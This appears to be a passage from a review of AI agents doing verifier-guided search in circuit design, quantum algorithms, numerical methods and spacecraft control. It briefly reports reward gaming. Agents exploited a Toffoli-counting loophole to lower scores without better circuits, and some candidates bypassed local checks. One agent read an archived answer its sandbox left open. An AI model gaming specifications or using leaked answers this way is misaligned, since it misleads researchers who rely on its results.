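RTLScout first has an agent rewrite the circuit's source code, then lets the agent mark parts of the circuit for gate-level optimisation. Next, it tries standard designs for the adders and multipliers inside the circuit. Finally, it runs a conventional optimiser for much longer on the best designs. The table shows the smallest area and the shortest delay that different combinations reached. The area and delay in the same row can come from different circuits.

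| Method | Smallest area (µm²) | Shortest delay (picoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 116 | 1,530 |
| Standard adders and multipliers only | 109 | 1,339 |
| Conventional optimiser only | 89 | 1,000 |
| Conventional optimiser only, twice the computing time | 88 | 1,000 |
| RTLScout without the final optimisation | 81 | 949 |
| Full RTLScout | 77 | 949 |

RTLScout reduced area by 34% and delay by 38% from the starting design. The conventional optimiser alone, given the same computing time it had in RTLScout's final phase, achieved about two thirds of the area reduction and nine tenths of the delay reduction. Compared with the optimiser's best results, RTLScout's smallest circuit is about 12% smaller and its fastest is 5% faster. Doubling the optimiser's computing time barely helped, so the agent contributed improvements that a longer conventional run would probably not have found.

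RTLScout's designs also beat a published reference synthesised with commercial tools. All these figures are based on a public model of a 7-nanometre process, not on a factory's own data, and they describe the circuit before its wires are laid out. For larger arithmetic circuits, Arnold and colleagues could not test every input, so they used at least a million test cases per candidate.

### Specifying a quantum program

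Classical computers cannot simulate general quantum programs on hundreds of qubits, and no existing quantum computer can run large programs. Shirobokov and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI, therefore had AI agents write Lean proofs of each new program's correctness and resource use.

Their specifications follow a scheme from ordinary computer science, in which a correctness claim consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition. For example, if $x = 3$ beforehand and the program adds 1 to $x$, then $x = 4$ afterwards. The proof works backwards from the postcondition. For $x$ to be 4 after the addition, it must be 3 before. In a longer program, the prover repeats this step from the last instruction to the first, then checks that the stated precondition guarantees the condition it has derived.

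A quantum state can meet a condition partially, to a degree between 0 and 1, which is the probability that a suitable measurement would confirm it. If $\Delta$ is the initial state, $\Theta$ the precondition and $\Psi$ the postcondition, then program $P$ is correct when, for every $\Delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \models \Theta] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[P(\Delta) \models \Psi].$$

The left side is the degree to which the initial state meets the precondition, and the right side is the degree to which the final state meets the postcondition. For example, the Hadamard gate turns the equal superposition $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$ into $|0\rangle$. If the postcondition is that the qubit is 0, working backwards gives the precondition that the qubit starts in this superposition. A qubit that starts as $|0\rangle$ meets the precondition to degree ½, and measuring it after the gate gives 0 half the time.

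For most tasks, the specification requires the program to act like a given transformation, exactly or within a stated error, and to return every temporary qubit to 0. A second theorem states the program's resource use. For circuits, this is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, with a Toffoli gate counted as four T gates. If later gates depend on a measurement, the theorem uses the outcome with the highest resource use. For programs with loops, the Lean theorem can instead give the average, weighting each step by the probability that the program reaches it. The agents must supply the number of temporary qubits, the circuit, its resource use and both proofs.

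The task of estimating a molecule's energies needed an especially careful specification. If it covered only the lowest energy, a circuit with no gates could pass, because the formula that converts the circuit's output into an energy could contain the right number. So Shirobokov and colleagues required the same circuit and formula to work for every energy level up to 0.1 hartree (the atomic unit of energy) above the lowest, with a typical error of at most 0.001 hartree. A formula that always gives the same number fails this test because that number can't be close enough to both ends of the range.

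### Agent teams and a loophole in the gate count

Each researcher launched a separate team, which could be a single agent or a hierarchy of specialists. All the large runs used Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model. The researchers put their knowledge of the field into the specifications and did not steer the agents during the search.

The teams shared a wiki that held the best verified program for each problem, reusable proofs, and notes on promising ideas and dead ends. A new program normally had to lower the cost by at least 5% to enter the wiki. Every four hours, the teams met in an online forum to propose ideas and criticise each other's. They gave no weight to claims made there until someone had proved them.

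The researchers traced each improvement on the three largest problems to its origin. On average, 61% of the cost reduction came from ideas within a team, 15% from other teams' wiki entries and 24% from the forum. The largest single improvement in one simulation, a 34% reduction, began as one team's forum proposal, which another team refined and proved. These shares don't measure how much worse isolated teams would have done.

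An independent verifier outside the agents' workspace checked every submission against the frozen specification using Lean's Comparator. It caught broken proofs and candidates that had bypassed the local checks, but not loopholes in the specifications. Agents exploited the way one specification counted Toffoli gates to lower the count without improving the circuit. The researchers and teams closed these loopholes by revising the specifications. Shirobokov and colleagues have published their specifications and verified programs, so outsiders can examine the counting rules too.

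The table shows the four results measured by the number of qubits times the number of T gates, where lower is better. Each cell gives the baseline first and the new program second.

| Problem | Qubits | T gates | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsin function | 245 → 100 | 440,576 → 3,698 | over 290 times |
| Energy loss in fusion fuel | 5,650 → 4,338 | 959 billion → 106 billion | 11.8 times |
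| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | 6,198 → 6,033 | 804 billion → 100 billion | 8.22 times |
| Energies of an enzyme | 481 → 333 | 2.26 billion → 1.31 billion | 2.49 times |

### How much of the arcsin gain needed proof

Quantum programs use the arcsin function to turn stored numbers into rotation angles, for example when they load data into a quantum state. The specification required an error of at most $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$ on all 16,777,217 inputs between −1 and 1.

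The agents began with kickmix circuits, the restricted kind that an ordinary computer can test quickly, and reached a cost of 498,168. They then switched to Lean and lowered it to 415,200 with a circuit that fast tests could still have handled. Finally, they used operations outside the kickmix set and reached 369,800. The baseline cost is about 108 million, so the overall gain is the product of three factors:

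$$\frac{108{,}000{,}000}{498{,}168} \approx 217, \qquad \frac{498{,}168}{415{,}200} \approx 1.20, \qquad \frac{415{,}200}{369{,}800} \approx 1.12.$$

Fast numerical tests were enough for the factor of 217. Only the last step, an 11% reduction, required circuits that these tests cannot handle.

That last step reduced the number of T gates in a table lookup. The circuit divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into 440 intervals and approximates $\arcsin(y) - y$ in each by a quadratic, $A + Bt + Ct^2$. It looks up $A$, $B$ and $C$ for the interval containing $y$. In the kickmix version, each bit of a coefficient is a combination of products of the interval number's bits, and each product takes four T gates. The new version puts the coefficient's qubit into a superposition of 0 and 1, records the products as a phase difference between the two branches, and lets the branches interfere to produce the correct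 bit. A block that combines $r$ products this way needs $2r + 2$ T gates instead of $4r$. The lookup stage, including an addition, went from 1,348 T gates to 894.

The baseline is a design that Häner, Roetteler and Svore published in 2018. The comparison favours it in some ways, because Shirobokov and colleagues counted only its two largest parts and its error is about eight times what the new specification allows. But they note that a newer circuit for inverse square roots could reduce the baseline's resource use by up to a factor of three, which would leave a still very large gain of roughly 100 times. The gain probably reflects how little effort people had put into this function as well as the strength of the search.

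### Three simulations too large to test

The three simulation programs are far too large to test numerically, so here the entire result depends on formal proof.

The first concerns nuclear fusion, where hydrogen fuel ignites only if it absorbs enough energy from the alpha particles the reaction produces. The program simulates one alpha particle and 218 electrons moving among 216 fixed protons. It runs in many small "walk steps", whose number is proportional to $\lambda$, the sum of the strengths of all the interactions. This sum has to cover every arrangement the qubits can represent, including physically impossible ones with many electrons in the same place.

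The agents' program switches the electrons from a description by momentum to one by position, where it can use the Pauli exclusion principle. This law allows at most two electrons, with opposite spins, at any point of the grid. For $n$ electrons at a point, the short-range part of the interaction needs the value $1 - n$. The circuit produces

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi n}{2}\right)$$

instead, which equals 1, 0 and −1 for $n = 0$, 1 and 2, as required. For $n = 3$ it gives 0 instead of −2, which is wrong. But its size never exceeds 1, so arrangements with many electrons at one point no longer increase $\lambda$. The program needs 12.8 times fewer steps than the baseline, although each step takes 42% more T gates.

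Allowing errors on some inputs also improved the circuits in the ecdsa.fail challenge, where tests only limited how often errors would occur. Here, the specification requires correct results only for states that obey the exclusion principle, and the agents proved that such states never put three electrons at one point.

The second simulation follows the 187 electrons and 47 nuclei of the molecule $\text{C}_{23}\text{H}_{20}\text{N}_3\text{O}$ for one femtosecond. To match the published baseline, the specification requires correct results on every input state, including impossible ones, so the new program could not use the same shortcut. It needs about 2.7 times fewer steps than the baseline and about a third of the T gates per step.

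One saving came from avoiding a direct calculation of $1/r$, which the program needs for the force between two particles at distance $r$. The circuit rescales the squared distance to a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and compares it with three registers, each in a uniform superposition of all its values. The number of registers that hold a smaller value is $k$ with probability

$$\binom{3}{k}x^k(1-x)^{3-k}.$$

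The circuit then uses $k$ to look up one of four stored numbers, $w_0$ to $w_3$. The average of these numbers, weighted by these probabilities, is a cubic polynomial in $x$ that closely approximates $1/r$. The sampling method was already in the literature, as was the idea behind a second saving, which treats a nucleus of charge 6 as six unit charges at the same point. The third saving copies a particle's coordinates instead of swapping them into place and back, and it extends a published technique for clearing temporary copies.

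The proof for this program shows that a circuit with the stated cost exists, but it does not list all the gates. The circuit needs about 3.3 million rotation angles, which nobody has computed yet, although an efficient method for computing them exists. Nobody has computed the baseline's angles either.

The third simulation estimates energies of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down most human medicines. At each step, the baseline looks up rotation angles in a table, using a binary number that identifies the current term. The new program stores most of this information in a row of qubits, at most one of which is 1, so it can read off the angles without T gates once it has prepared the row. In 2025, Caesura and colleagues found such an encoding slightly worse than the binary one because it needs more qubits, and suggested a mixture of the two. The agents' program uses a mixture in two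 places, which accounts for over 95% of the T gates saved per step.

In two of the three cases, Shirobokov and colleagues strengthened the baseline before comparing. They added later published improvements to the enzyme estimate, which roughly halved the resources it required and reduced the gain from 5.2 times to 2.49. A similar update for the molecule reduced the gain from 11.2 times to 8.22. For the fusion problem, they used the less resource-intensive of two methods in the original paper, while the other would have given a gain of about 150 times. They do not describe updating that baseline with later work, so the gain of 11.8 times comes from a less demanding comparison than the other two.

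### Parallel search: old methods combined and a new one

In the parallel version of Grover's search algorithm, a program searches a list of $N$ items, $k of which are marked, and can make $m$ queries at once in each round. Shirobokov and colleagues asked for programs that never fail and use as few rounds as possible on average when $N$ is large. They compared 121 combinations of $m$ and $k$, with both values being powers of two from 1 to 1,024. The results hold for all sufficiently large $N$, so they too depend on formal proof.

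For finding any one marked item, they measured rounds relative to

$$\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{\frac{N}{mk}}.$$

When either $m$ or $k$ is 1, the best known methods need $\frac12 + \frac1\pi \approx 0.818$ of this amount, and the agents' programs matched them. When both are at least 2, the best published methods need between 0.942 and 0.997, while the new programs still need 0.818, which makes them up to 1.22 times faster. For finding all the marked items, the new programs improved on the baseline by a factor of up to 2.57 whenever there was more than one marked item.

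Some of these gains come from combining published methods without changing them. One program runs a recent method that uses gentler measurements in several places at once, and restarts only the search that has just found an item. Most of the baselines for several queries and several marked items each come from a single paper, so a combination that nobody had written down counts as an improvement. For finding all the items, the main published source gave only the growth rate of one part of its method, so Shirobokov and colleagues had to choose a concrete version to compare with.

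The largest gains came from a mechanism described as new. The program holds a superposition of all possible sets of $m$ items. Each round of queries flips the sign of every set that contains an odd number of the remaining marked items. Between rounds, a fixed operation shifts the superposition towards sets that contain all the remaining marked items, and a final query records those items together.

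This method requires one machine that can entangle all $m$ query slots, while the main baselines run $m$ separate searches. The comparison ignores this difference because it counts only rounds of queries, not the operations between them. Theorists commonly count this way, but those operations would take time on a real machine, so reducing query rounds by a factor of 2.57 would not necessarily make a search 2.57 times faster.

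### Counted cost and real hardware

The number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates is a reasonable measure for one common design of quantum computer, which protects its qubits with a surface code (a standard error-correcting code) and performs T gates one after another. In this design, the number of T gates determines how long a program runs, and the number of qubits determines how large the machine must be. The measure is less accurate for a machine that performs many T gates in parallel or stores idle qubits using few resources.

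All three simulation programs use fewer qubits and fewer T gates than their baselines, so they are better however one weighs the two counts, though the size of the gain depends on the weighting. For the molecule simulation, the product of the two counts is 8.22 times smaller, but the qubit count is only 2.7% lower, so the program would be hardly any easier to fit on a small machine.

The specifications also leave out error correction, the routing of qubits across the machine, and the preparation of the initial state. Researchers expect early error-corrected machines to perform about a million operations, but the enzyme program needs 1.31 billion T gates. Conventional computers can already solve this model of the enzyme. Shirobokov and colleagues use it because it is a standard benchmark, and expect the circuit improvements to carry over to the larger models needed to answer the chemical question.

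### Three compilation problems and their baselines

The effect of the baseline is especially clear in work at Phasecraft, a quantum software company. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) let agents compete on three problems that arise in turning a simulation into a circuit. Each problem has a fixed, exact verifier that does not need to simulate a quantum state.

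An agent also built the verifiers, in dialogue with a researcher. Before the competition opened, each verifier had to give the right result on a case with a known solution, reject a set of deliberately broken answers and, where possible, reproduce published figures. These tests exposed serious errors. One verifier left out parts of the physical model. Another checked a circuit's phases but not the bits it produced, so it would have accepted wrong circuits that used half the resources a correct one needs. Claude models wrote both the verifiers' code and the competing programs, so the two could have shared the same misunderstandings. Basing some of the tests on published figures and exhaustive searches reduced this risk.

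| Problem | Cost counted | Reference | Best result | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representing electrons on a 15-by-15 grid | Total length of operator strings | 17,025 | 10,749 | 37% |
| Moving qubits on an 8-by-8 grid | SWAP gates | 2,016 | 552 | 73% |
| Building an eight-qubit circuit | CNOT gates | 73 | 25 | 66% |

In the first problem, an encoding represents each basic electron operator as a string of single-qubit operators. Shorter strings generally need fewer gates. An encoding is valid if every pair of strings anticommutes, meaning that swapping their order changes the sign of their product. The agents' key idea was to choose a string $P$ and multiply every string in the encoding that anticommutes with $P$ by $P$. The resulting strings still anticommute with each other, so each move produces another valid encoding.

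The 37% reduction is relative to the Jordan–Wigner encoding, the oldest and best-known method. The agents beat the best published result from a specialised optimiser, 13,942, by 23%. But when Crichigno and Flammia scored other standard encodings with their own program, one encoding reached 12,020 without any optimiser. The agents improved on that by about 11%.

The circuit-building problem has the best evidence of quality, at least at small sizes. The reference method computes each required combination of bits separately and then undoes the computation. The agent instead looked for a single sequence of CNOT gates in which every combination appears at some point. It also replaced some combinations using identities such as

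$$(-1)^{a \oplus b} = (-1)^a(-1)^b,$$

whose right side needs no CNOT gates at all. An exhaustive search established that its circuits are optimal for up to four qubits. There was only one target circuit of each type at each size, however, and the agent's program stores a ready-made answer for each, so it is not a general method.

The largest reduction was measured against the weakest baseline. In the qubit-moving problem, only neighbouring qubits can interact, so SWAP gates have to bring the right pairs together. The reference method brings every pair together, even though only 25 to 75% of the pairs needed to interact in the test problems. Before any agent competed, Crichigno and Flammia found that a simple greedy rule beat this method on every problem they tried. The first agent's program used 72% fewer SWAP gates, and later work improved on it by less than 2%. Crichigno and Flammia did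 not compare the program with existing heuristics for closely related routing problems. On all but the smallest grids, the reference method still gives the circuit with the fewest layers of gates. Since qubits lose information over time, the agents' circuits could perform worse on some real devices despite using far fewer SWAP gates.

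## Controlled experiments on feedback and prior knowledge

When a team of agents finds a better circuit, the model, the feedback, the researchers' hints and the number of attempts all contribute. Most reported results vary several of these at once, so a better circuit alone does not show which was responsible. Some researchers have therefore compared searches that differ mainly in one factor.

### Showing the model its earlier results

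To simulate the flow of heat, a computer stores temperatures at the points of a grid and approximates each derivative by a weighted sum of nearby values. The weights are hardest to choose at the ends of the grid, where there are no neighbours on one side. A *mimetic* operator is a set of weights that also obeys rules of calculus exactly, such as integration by parts,

$$\int_0^1 f'g\,dx + \int_0^1 fg'\,dx = f(1)g(1) - f(0)g(0),$$

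with sums over the grid in place of the integrals. An established sixth-order operator satisfies only a looser version of this rule. With it, the energy of a simulated heat flow can rise by 6.6% before it falls, although under the exact equation it can only fall.

In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), de Curtò and de Zarzà used language models to look for alternative operators. The model proposes a plan that sets, for example, how many grid points each sum near the boundary may use. A separate program solves for the weights, and a fixed verifier tests the operator's algebra and its accuracy on sample equations. The language-model searches differed in what information the model received about earlier candidates. In the table, an illumination archive is a collection of good examples of many different designs.

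| Source of the plans | Plans | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, full measurements of earlier candidates | 120 | 66 | 55.0% |
| Language model, illumination archive | 120 | 64 | 53.3% |
| Sampling guided by expert knowledge | 240 | 120 | 50.0% |
| Language model, only the structure of earlier candidates | 120 | 32 | 26.7% |
| Statistical model fitted to earlier results | 240 | 57 | 23.8% |
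| Language model, no archive | 120 | 20 | 16.7% |
| Random sampling | 240 | 32 | 13.3% |

Without a record of earlier candidates, the language models did little better than chance. Giving them full measurements more than tripled their success rate. But sampling guided by expert knowledge, with no language model, did nearly as well and found good operators sooner. When de Curtò and de Zarzà compared how quickly the best score rose over the first 12 plans of each run, only the expert-guided search had a statistically significant lead over random sampling.

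Another experiment tested whether a model should repair a failed plan or start afresh, with repairs offered at random. The verifier accepted 20 of 42 repaired plans (48%) and 25 of 55 fresh ones (45%), so repair made no detectable difference. This is probably because the faults were not local. Among 638 plans that allowed no valid weights and had an identifiable conflict, 637 broke the integration-by-parts rule, which ties all the weights together, so changing one detail of such a plan rarely helps.

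The gain from feedback is large, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. Three language models took turns in different roles, and de Curtò and de Zarzà drew up the schedule separately for each condition, so they call the comparison "not fully causal". The best operator came from a condition whose success rate was not significantly better than chance, in which the model had seen only the structure of earlier candidates. A search for one excellent candidate can therefore benefit from a condition that performs poorly on average.

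Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026), in *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, found a similar split between reliability and the best result. Their system translates functions from Geant4, a particle-physics simulator, into GPU code. When a candidate fails, the system records the combination of choices that caused the failure, along with the evidence. Later prompts include these records, and a separate program blocks or repairs any candidate that repeats a recorded mistake.

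With the records, 90% of proposals passed the correctness checks, compared with 55% without them. The best program's throughput gain on withheld inputs was similar in both conditions, at 68.6% with the records and 66.5% without. The records increased the total cost of model calls by 46% but lowered the cost per passing proposal by about 11%. The experiment was very small, covering only the settings for running the code, and its model calls cost about 13 cents. The pass rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 proposals per condition. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the model learning from the records from the effect of the blocking program alone.

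### Feedback and selection in spacecraft control

A model that starts close to the answer has less to gain from feedback. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues searched for spacecraft controllers that come with a mathematical guarantee. For docking, the guarantee is a function $V$ of the spacecraft's position and velocity that shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step:

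$$V(z_n) \le \rho^n\, V(z_0), \qquad \rho < 1.$$

From this, the verifier calculates the maximum number of steps docking can take, using exact fractions. The proposer chooses the numbers in both the controller and $V$. A language model wrote roughly one in eight candidates, and random mutation produced the rest.

In the control runs, the prompt showed only the starting population, not the later results. GPT-6 Astra reached a median guarantee of 38 steps with or without feedback. Its first eight proposals already guaranteed docking in about 40 steps, which left little to improve. The open model gpt-oss-120b reached 95 steps with feedback and 104.5 without, but chance could explain the difference. On a second problem, pursuing a target that can change course, gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse with feedback, which chance could also explain. Feedback had a detectable benefit only for GPT-5.6-sol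 on the pursuit problem, and that result narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. These comparisons used 12 to 20 pairs of runs, so they could have missed a modest effect.

Using the verifier to decide which candidates survive made a much larger difference, even without a language model. Jain and colleagues ran a search using only random mutation and ranked the controllers by simulated performance. When they reserved half the places in the population for controllers with a valid guarantee, 515 of 10,120 new candidates had one, compared with none when they dropped this rule. They then tried to construct new guarantees for 9,399 controllers from the search without the rule, and succeeded for two. The others may be safe, but these methods could not certify them. For docking at least, checking only the finished designs would have yielded almost no certified controllers.

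Expert knowledge was again hard to beat. Searches using GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6-sol guaranteed docking in about 38 steps, compared with 52 for the best standard method. Jain and colleagues then wrote a conventional optimiser that targets the same guarantee directly. It reached 40 steps, which was not detectably different from either model's result. On a third problem, controlling a spacecraft's orientation, a hand-tuned controller had a larger guaranteed range than the median result of every search, although one run in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all the proposals slightly exceeded that controller's range.

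### Removing the hints

When a model recovers the hidden structure of a problem, the prompt may already have contained part of it. *Discovery or Recall?*, an unsigned web page from 2026 that describes runs on a Yale computing cluster, tests this by removing information step by step. In its three tasks, ShinkaEvolve designs small quantum circuits with adjustable angles. A fixed program trains each circuit to classify data and scores it mainly on accuracy.

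The first task is to classify tic-tac-toe positions into three outcomes. Each square has its own qubit, and a circuit can have a three-qubit gate on any of the 84 triples of squares. Eight of these triples are the winning lines. When the starting file listed the winning lines, all 916 three-qubit gates in the run were on them, which shows only that the models could use an answer they had been given.

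The experimenters then hid the name of the game and secretly renumbered the squares. On an ordinary board, squares 0, 1 and 2 form the top row, but after the renumbering they do not form a line. The true winning lines remain as useful as before for classifying positions. A model that relies on memory will place gates on the wrong triples, which makes recall detectable. In a further version, the prompt gave no information about the data. The table shows how many of the three-qubit gates were on true winning lines.

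| Information in the prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game unnamed, squares renumbered | 35 of 89 | 0 of 46 | 7 of 95 |
| Nothing about the data | 1 of 180 | 3 of 52 | 12 of 18 |

Random placement would put 9.5% of gates on winning lines. A better baseline is 27%, because the prompt also listed which pairs of qubits could share a two-qubit gate. These pairs are neighbouring squares, so a model that tends to place gates on triples of linked qubits often hits a row or column. It cannot find the diagonals this way, and no run used either diagonal unless the starting file included the winning lines.

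Of GPT-5.6-sol's 18 gates, 12 were on lines of the renumbered board, but those 12 cover only three different triples of squares. A new circuit inherits its parent's gates, so one choice can be counted many times. Seven of the 12 were on squares 2, 4 and 6, which are a diagonal of the ordinary board as well as a line on the renumbered one. Counting each triple once leaves 3 of 7, which is not significantly above the 27% baseline, so the result is not good evidence that the model discovered the new lines.

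In the version with renumbered squares, GPT-5.6-sol worked out from the form of the data that the game was tic-tac-toe. Over five generations it placed eight gates on the lines it remembered from an ordinary board, but only one of those lines was correct under the new numbering. These circuits scored below its earlier best, so it abandoned the idea, but the scores did not lead it to the correct lines.

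The lines seem worth finding. *Symmetry Alone Is Not an Ansatz* (2026) reports that an existing circuit for the same task became more accurate on new positions when gates on these lines were added, although this also raised the number of adjustable parameters from 54 to 90.

Inherited choices can also distort much larger comparisons. *Large language model agents for dispersion engineering of visible achromatic metalenses* (2026), a paper on flat-lens design, reports that 108 of 628 language-model proposals passed every check, compared with 76 of 628 from a control method. Chance would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time if all the proposals were independent, but nearly 10% of the time when the analysis groups proposals by ancestry.

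### One sentence about a graph

The second task in *Discovery or Recall?* is to decide whether a network of eight nodes is connected. Each input has 28 bits, one for each possible link. Renaming the nodes does not change the answer, so a good circuit should treat all eight qubits alike. The prompt never mentioned networks or symmetry, but one version said that each of the 28 features acts on a particular pair of qubits.

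GPT-5.6-sol inferred from the information about pairs that the data were networks, since eight nodes have exactly 28 pairs, and in generation 33 it proposed a fully symmetric circuit. Its best circuit classified 96% of the test networks correctly. Without that information, no model produced a fully symmetric circuit in 80 generations, and GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy was 90%. The experimenters first considered the symmetric circuit a discovery, but later concluded that the model had only made a one-step inference from what it had been told.

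They attribute the difference to a single sentence, but the prompts on the page differ in more than that. The second prompt also omits the number of features and how the circuit reads out its answer, and it moves the surrounding code out of view. With the extra information, only one of three models succeeded, apparently in a single run. The five fully symmetric circuits on the page come from the same run, so they count as one success. The result shows that a harmless-looking description can contain most of an answer, but not how often a search would find the symmetry with or without that description.

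The third task, classifying states of a ring of spins, was uninformative because the fixed parts of the program already solved it. When the experimenters increased the reward for using few parameters, the best-scoring circuit had no gates.

The scores also limit what can be concluded from these tasks, because they depend on how well a circuit trains. A useful gate that trains badly looks useless, whereas an exact verifier can establish that a circuit is correct. The tic-tac-toe runs with the lines in the starting file also used different models and more generations than the first runs without them. Renumbering is still a good method because it makes recall and discovery lead to different circuits. A larger study could repeat it with several runs per model and a hidden structure that shares no lines with the familiar one.

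### Making a model forget an algorithm

Another way to separate recall from discovery is to remove the answer from the model. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), Zhao, Luo and colleagues trained existing models further until they mostly stopped revealing what they knew about a chosen algorithm. Training a new model without, say, Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths would be far too expensive. The researchers then gave the models programming problems that need an algorithm as fast as the chosen one. A solution had to pass a set of tests within a time limit.

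The experiment covered 20 well-known algorithms and three models, with 128 attempts for each combination. Without hints, the models between them recovered 11 of the algorithms, including Dijkstra's and Euclid's, but none recovered the other nine, which include Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. When given a step-by-step description of Strassen's method, one model succeeded in 88% of its attempts, so it could still program the algorithm once it had the idea.

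Zhao and colleagues also varied the feedback by having a second copy of the model diagnose the error after a failed attempt. This raised the success rate on some algorithms, because the models otherwise tended to give up, but it did not help them recover any additional algorithms. Feedback seems to have helped the models finish an approach more than find a new one.

Some knowledge may survive the training and make a model look more inventive than it is, or the training may damage related skills and make it look less inventive. The models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the nine failures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. In a simpler test that included models of up to 31 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues only prevented the model from writing words related to the algorithm's name, and the recovery rate fell by 19 to 39%. They interpret the drop as a sign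 that the models relied on memory, but blocking words could also have disrupted the models' reasoning.

With stronger models, researchers can change the problem instead. Jain and colleagues halved the power of one of the spacecraft's thrusters, after which only 1 of 20 designs that Astra had produced for the original problem still had a valid guarantee. When the prompt described the change, Astra matched its original result of 38 steps in all four runs that finished before reaching the spending limit, so it was not just repeating a fixed set of numbers. But Jain and colleagues point out that this tests adaptation to a stated change and cannot distinguish recall of a general method from reasoning. Another of their agents read an archived answer that its sandbox had left accessible.

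### Evolution against repeated sampling

A search may also succeed because it makes many attempts. Researchers can test this by asking the same model for independent solutions and keeping the best. They usually give both methods the same number of proposals, which favours evolutionary search because its prompts include earlier programs and so use more computation.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They analysed 600 runs by three evolutionary systems on five tasks, all with the small model GPT-5 mini. A proposal took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as an independent sample.

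With the same number of tokens for both methods, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than the other method's in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was 23 to 28% higher. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On this problem, repeatedly editing a good solution kept improving it.

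A check of the programs found that the verifier had accepted a scheduling program that scored five times the baseline by placing only 3 of 300 transactions. With such programs removed, evolution's apparent advantage in that case fell to 2%.

A difference of a few percent can still determine whether a search makes a discovery. In circle packing, the published totals of competing systems differ by less than 0.01%, so a method that falls 4% short is far from the record. When the comparison ended, the evolutionary systems' scores were still rising, while those from independent sampling had mostly levelled off, so a larger budget would probably favour evolution.

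The gap also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results on the two mathematical tasks. On a data-transfer task, evolution's advantage was 53 to 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% or less with GPT-5 mini. The ranking of the evolutionary systems can also change with the number of runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the system that ranked worst on one task after a single run ranked best after 40 runs.

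*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of \$20 for each method on each problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier working programs regardless of their scores, did so on six. That result casts doubt on elaborate rules for selecting parents, but not on building on earlier programs. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' tests on a GPU program, reusing earlier candidates gave most of the improvement.

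Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and a comparison on a small budget misses differences that appear later in the search. On the problem of how many equal, non-overlapping spheres can touch a central one of the same size in eleven dimensions, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and both simple methods reached 438. AlphaEvolve had reached 593, probably with far more computation.

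In two tests by Gideoni and colleagues, human knowledge mattered more than the choice of search method. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for packing circles includes expert advice, such as placing circles at the corners of the square. All three runs with this prompt reached the best known total, compared with one of three runs with a minimal prompt. On another problem, where lower scores are better, every method stopped at 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482.

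These comparisons used models from 2025, and the best method may be different with a stronger model. Jain and colleagues ran a small test with newer models, in which a language model ran the whole search for a docking controller and the score was simulated performance. With GPT-5.6-sol, they compared four optimisers from two starting designs, and the optimiser that did best from one design did worst from the other. When they kept one optimiser and replaced the model with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6-sol or Claude Opus 5.5, results improved by 6 to 10% from one starting design and by 43 to 44% from the other. However, the newer models also ran at a higher reasoning setting, so part of the improvement may have come from longer reasoning.

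## New results under exact checking, and research that lacks it

The main doubt about a rediscovery is that the model may have recalled the answer. Solving an open problem avoids this doubt, provided the problem really was open. But a new theorem with a machine-checked proof is not necessarily a success for verifier-guided search, because the model may have worked out the whole argument in ordinary prose and used the proof checker only at the end. In 2026, AI systems produced important results both through verifier-guided search and by checking an argument only once it was complete.

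### AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), uses the checker during its search. A user supplies a Lean file that states a theorem and has a `sorry` in place of the proof. The language model may edit only the marked parts of the file. For a yes-or-no question, the model also fills in a marked blank for the answer.

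The basic version runs several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro independently. Lean compiles each copy's proof after every turn, and if the proof fails, the error message goes into the next prompt. When a session ends without a proof, the model adds a comment to the file with lessons from the session, and the next session starts from that file.

The full version adds AlphaProof and an evolutionary search over unfinished proofs. AlphaProof, an older theorem prover trained by reinforcement learning, tries to fill the remaining gaps. Sometimes it instead proves that a missing step is false, so the model can change its plan. Lean can't rank the unfinished proofs for the search because it rejects them all. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore have a cheaper model compare them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and convert the comparisons into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. They use the ratings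 only to choose which attempts to build on.

Their worked example is Erdős problem 125. Let $A$ be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and $B$ the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums $a + b$ make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to $N$, however large $N$ is. The agent proved that they do not. Its first outline left the main difficulty in a single lemma, which AlphaProof failed to prove. The model then split the lemma into smaller ones, the first about powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, and AlphaProof proved them all.

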